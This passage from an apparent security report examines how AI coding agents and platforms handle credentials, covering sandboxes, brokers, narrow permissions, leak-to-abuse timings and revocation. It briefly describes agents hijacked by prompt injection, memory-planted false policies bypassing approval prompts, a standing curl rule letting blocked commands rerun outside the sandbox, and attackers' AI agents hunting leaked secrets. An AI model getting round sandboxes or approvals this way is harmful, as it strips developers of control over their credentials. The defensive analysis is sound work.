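| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

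These scores are the researchers' judgments about a type of product their employer sells. They are not measured probabilities, so a fall from 25 to 4 doesn't mean 84% of the risk has gone. The score for pasted secrets is especially doubtful, because a vault can't stop anyone from pasting a key into a chat, and none of the probes tested whether people paste secrets less often once they have a vault.

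The small reductions are more informative because the researchers had no commercial reason to understate the benefit. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, which could be a change of one point in one rating. A token that can delete a repository can still delete it when the token is stored in a vault. The score for prompt injection stayed at 12 because the attacker wants to control what the agent does and often doesn't need the key.

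### What coding agents and platforms offered by late 2026

Several companies had built brokers or similar protections into their products by late 2026. The comparison below comes from their documentation, which describes how the products are meant to work and isn't evidence that they resist attack.

| Product | What the agent's environment contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted sandbox, with a vault | A placeholder that a network proxy replaces for approved hosts | The agent can still read ordinary environment variables |
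| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | No configured secrets once setup is over | The agent can't use those secrets later in the task |
| Anthropic's managed agents, with a vault | A placeholder that the service replaces for listed hosts | Replacement in the request body may be risky |
| Claude Code on the web | A limited credential for a Git proxy | The proxy handles only Git |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Any credentials that the developer has not blocked | The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands |
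| Docker's sandboxes | A dummy value | The real key stays outside only if the proxy manages it |

OpenAI offers two ways to handle secrets. With a vault, the code uses a placeholder throughout the task, and OpenAI never returns the stored value, even to someone managing the vault. Codex in the cloud instead gives secrets to the setup scripts, which may need them to download private packages, and removes them before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so a developer who enters a key as an ordinary variable instead of a secret gives it to the agent. If a setup script writes a secret to a file, that copy presumably remains when the agent starts.

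Anthropic's Git proxy keeps the GitHub token out of the sandbox and limits what the agent can do with it. *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the Git program in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks each Git operation, for example that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token. A hijacked agent could still push harmful code to that branch, but it couldn't rewrite the others.

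On a developer's own machine, Claude Code relies more on configuration. The blog Arrange Act Assert warns that the sandbox restricts writing much more than reading, so by default a sandboxed command can still open credential files. A separate setting lets the developer list files and environment variables to protect. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands then can't read those files, and Claude Code removes the variables before each command runs. A command that needs a protected credential will fail, because the setting provides no other way to use it. The developer may then be tempted to exempt the command from the sandbox, which would give it the developer's full access.

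Vendors' descriptions don't always make clear where the real key goes. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026) states that agents in its OpenShell product never see real API keys, but the same page describes the gateway injecting credentials into the sandbox during setup. If those are the real keys, the protection depends on what the agent can read inside the sandbox. Buyers should ask whether the agent's environment ever contains the real key, because a key stored in a vault can still be copied there.

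### Limiting what a request can do

A broker needs limits on authority alongside it, and each limit stops only some kinds of theft and misuse.

| Limit | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A thief or hijacked agent doing more than the original task requires | Harm that the task's own permissions allow |
| Short-lived tokens | Someone using an old copy from a log or repository | Someone using the token immediately |
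| Approval of risky actions | An agent taking a harmful action that an attentive person recognises | A thief using a stolen key elsewhere, or a person approving out of habit |
| Destination lists | An agent sending a key directly to an attacker's server | A leak through an approved site, or the use of a key already stolen |

Narrow permissions are probably the most useful of the four, because they help whether an attacker steals the key or hijacks the agent. They would have made a large difference to the 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found on public websites. Those tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, including administrator access to 7,942 of them. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, and some gave access to none.

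Owners often don't know what their keys can do. One developer of radio-transmitter firmware told Demir and colleagues that an exposed token could only read public repositories, then checked and found it had full access. Another organisation had deliberately published an Amazon key that could only add records to one data stream. Anyone could use it to submit junk data or run up costs, but could not read or delete anything. An ordinary key can do far more damage. Rudgers (2026), in *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover*, describes attackers who started with keys in a public storage folder and had full control of an Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes.

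Short-lived tokens help most against forgotten copies. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log a month later. But an attacker who tries it six minutes after it leaks may have 54 minutes left to use it, which is long enough to copy a database. Short lifetimes also don't stop an attacker who stays in control of an agent that can keep requesting new tokens.

Approval works only if a person reads the request and understands it. In its own simulated attacks, Microsoft found cases in which people ignored the approval prompts, and others in which a false policy planted in the agent's memory bypassed them. A permanent rule that lets Claude Code run curl, a program for sending web requests, also lets it repeat a blocked curl command outside the sandbox without asking, even if the developer approved the rule months earlier for something harmless. Each request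 would probably get more attention if agents asked only before deletions, payments and publishing.

Lists that restrict where an agent can send data work even when a key is disguised. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in the cloud is offline by default while the agent works. Claude Code can restrict the domains that shell commands reach, but developers have to separately restrict its built-in tool for fetching web pages.

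A system can safely leave a credential within the agent's reach if the credential's permissions are narrow enough. OpenAI does this with the key that connects a sandbox to its service. Code written by the agent can read the key, but the key can only be used to connect an environment. OpenAI tells developers to keep the application key, which has wider permissions, outside the sandbox.

### How soon strangers try an exposed key

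For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a live Amazon key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came after 6 minutes, and most first uses came at around 8 minutes.

Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation made 126 of these requests, repeatedly checking whether keys from 32 repositories still worked. A machine running the scanner TruffleHog made another eight checks. Only the remaining five requests, all from one computer, did more than check a key. They listed the cloud machines and databases in the accounts behind two of the keys. Outsiders therefore used keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories.

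These uses were unauthorized, so they count as misuse under this report's definition, but nearly all only checked whether the key worked. An attacker might run the same check before selling the key or returning later. Some of the people responsible may have been researchers. Codatus published the test in June 2026 while developing a service to warn companies when a repository becomes public, so it had an interest in making the danger seem urgent. Its timings still agree fairly well with an earlier study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which attackers used Amazon keys within five minutes of their exposure on GitHub.

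Attackers now also use AI agents to search for leaked secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that attack computer systems, to search GitHub for application secrets, which the agents then used to act inside the affected organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case in which an agent began copying data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets, five minutes after it started searching. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

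The GitGuardian-sponsored Help Net Security article argues that agents have shortened the time between a leak and its first abuse. This case doesn't show that, because the five minutes are counted from the start of the search, and the secret could have been public for years by then. Unit 42 had already recorded use within five minutes of a leak. The clearer change is that once someone finds a key, an agent can work out how to exploit an unfamiliar service without an expert directing it.

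### What automatic revocation achieves

Some services restrict a leaked key before its owner acts. When GitHub's scanner recognised the Amazon keys in Codatus' test, it reported them to Amazon, which attached a quarantine policy that removes a key's most dangerous permissions. Amazon did this even for keys in repositories that had been public for only 60 seconds. But the quarantine came 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure, and strangers had started using keys within minutes.

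Quarantine can still prevent expensive damage. When Unit 42's researchers removed it by hand to see what attackers would do, the attackers created many cloud machines and used them to mine cryptocurrency. A quarantined key might be much less useful to a thief who was slow or waited to sell it.

This protection depends on where the key leaks. In ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, a researcher published an Amazon key on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, and neither GitLab nor Amazon detected it within a week. The test used only one key, and either company may have improved its detection since, but it shows that developers shouldn't assume a service will notice a leak. Automatic revocation also requires someone to recognise the secret and know who issued it, so it is of little use for a database password.

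### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many leaked secrets remain live for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. About one in twelve of the secrets that still worked in January 2025 therefore stopped working within a year. At that pace, it would take almost eight years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working.

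The sample contains only secrets that GitGuardian could test and that had not been revoked when it first tested them, so the 64% figure doesn't apply to all leaked secrets. Some of the secrets that still work may belong to abandoned, empty accounts. GitHub's 40-day average for revoking a credential by hand is consistent with the retest because it excludes owners who never revoke. Several years is still more than enough time for an attacker who searches old code.

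Demir and colleagues measured how long keys had been visible on public websites. They took keys that worked in September 2025 and looked for them in older copies of the same pages. The keys had been visible for an average of 12 months, with a range of 1 to 60. This method overstates how long a typical exposure lasts, because a key that stays up for years is more likely to appear in a survey on any given date than one that is up for a week. But the exposures had not ended when the researchers measured them, so the average understates the total exposure of the keys in the sample.

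### When the secure store is breached

The usual advice for avoiding leaks is to move keys out of code and into protected storage, but this doesn't protect them if someone gains access to the storage itself. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secret store where developers could save keys for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. A developer who had kept every key out of prompts, code and logs might still have had to replace them all.

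This incident was a breach of the platform itself, and no model revealed anything. Kenney and colleagues point out that hosted agent platforms concentrate many customers' credentials in one place. Users couldn't check whether the intruder had taken their secrets, so they had to treat every secret that might have been affected as disclosed.

GitGuardian found a similar weakness in Smithery.ai, a registry that hosts MCP servers. A flaw in how Smithery built its servers exposed a token with excessive permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and obtain the API keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian's discovery of the flaw isn't evidence that anyone stole the keys.

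A broker leaves fewer places to steal a key from, but the broker itself becomes a much more valuable target. Encrypting the stored keys helps if a thief copies the disk. It helps less if an intruder controls the running broker, because the broker must be able to use every key it holds. Kenney and colleagues did not verify their product's encryption, its separation of customers' data or its controls on administrators. For most developers, a well-run broker is probably still safer than copies of keys in configuration files and chat transcripts, but its keys should have narrow permissions and be easy to replace. After an AI agent later breached Hugging Face, GitGuardian similarly recommended shorter-lived access, tighter permissions and faster revocation.

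### Why deleting a secret is not enough

Deleting a leaked key from a file stops new visitors from finding it there, but the service still accepts the key. In Codatus' test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository had become private again. Meli and colleagues noted in 2019 that rewriting a project's Git history to remove the key also doesn't help against someone who monitors new commits and has already copied it.

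Many owners nevertheless only delete the exposed key. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of websites that exposed working keys, then checked the sites and keys daily for two weeks and again on day 172.

| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two starting numbers differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the exposures but revoked only 26% of the keys. Only about 10% of exposures normally disappear in a month, so the emails probably caused most of the removals. But by day 172, many of the removed exposures had come back. The researchers think the websites had accidentally published the same keys again, which could happen when a team rebuilds a site from old code. A key that returns this way is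 dangerous unless its owner has revoked it.

Teams put off rotating credentials mainly because they fear breaking something. GitGuardian describes credentials that teams have copied into several repositories, build systems and container images, and shared with outside suppliers. If a forgotten program still uses the old key, revoking that key may cause an outage, while leaving it active causes no visible problem until somebody misuses it. Demir and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their finding that the most popular websites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones. Some owners also believed that their keys were safe to publish, or that removing them had solved the problem.

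Some security teams also wait for a scanner to confirm that a key works before they act. GitGuardian, which sells a product that ranks alerts about leaked secrets, estimates that this approach misses 46% of critical secrets because no automatic test exists for them. A team that finds a database password in a public file shouldn't need proof that outsiders can log in before changing the password.

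In a routine rotation, the owner creates a new key, moves every program to it, checks that nothing still uses the old one, and then revokes it. After a leak, this order gives a thief more time to use the old key. If a thief could do serious harm with the key, it is usually better to revoke it at once and accept a short outage. The owner should then check how the key was used while it was exposed. A thief with administrator access may have created another account or key, and revoking the original wouldn't remove it.

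A broker can make all of this easier if programs get the credential only through it. The team then has one record to update instead of a dozen copies to find, and the agents can keep using the same placeholder.
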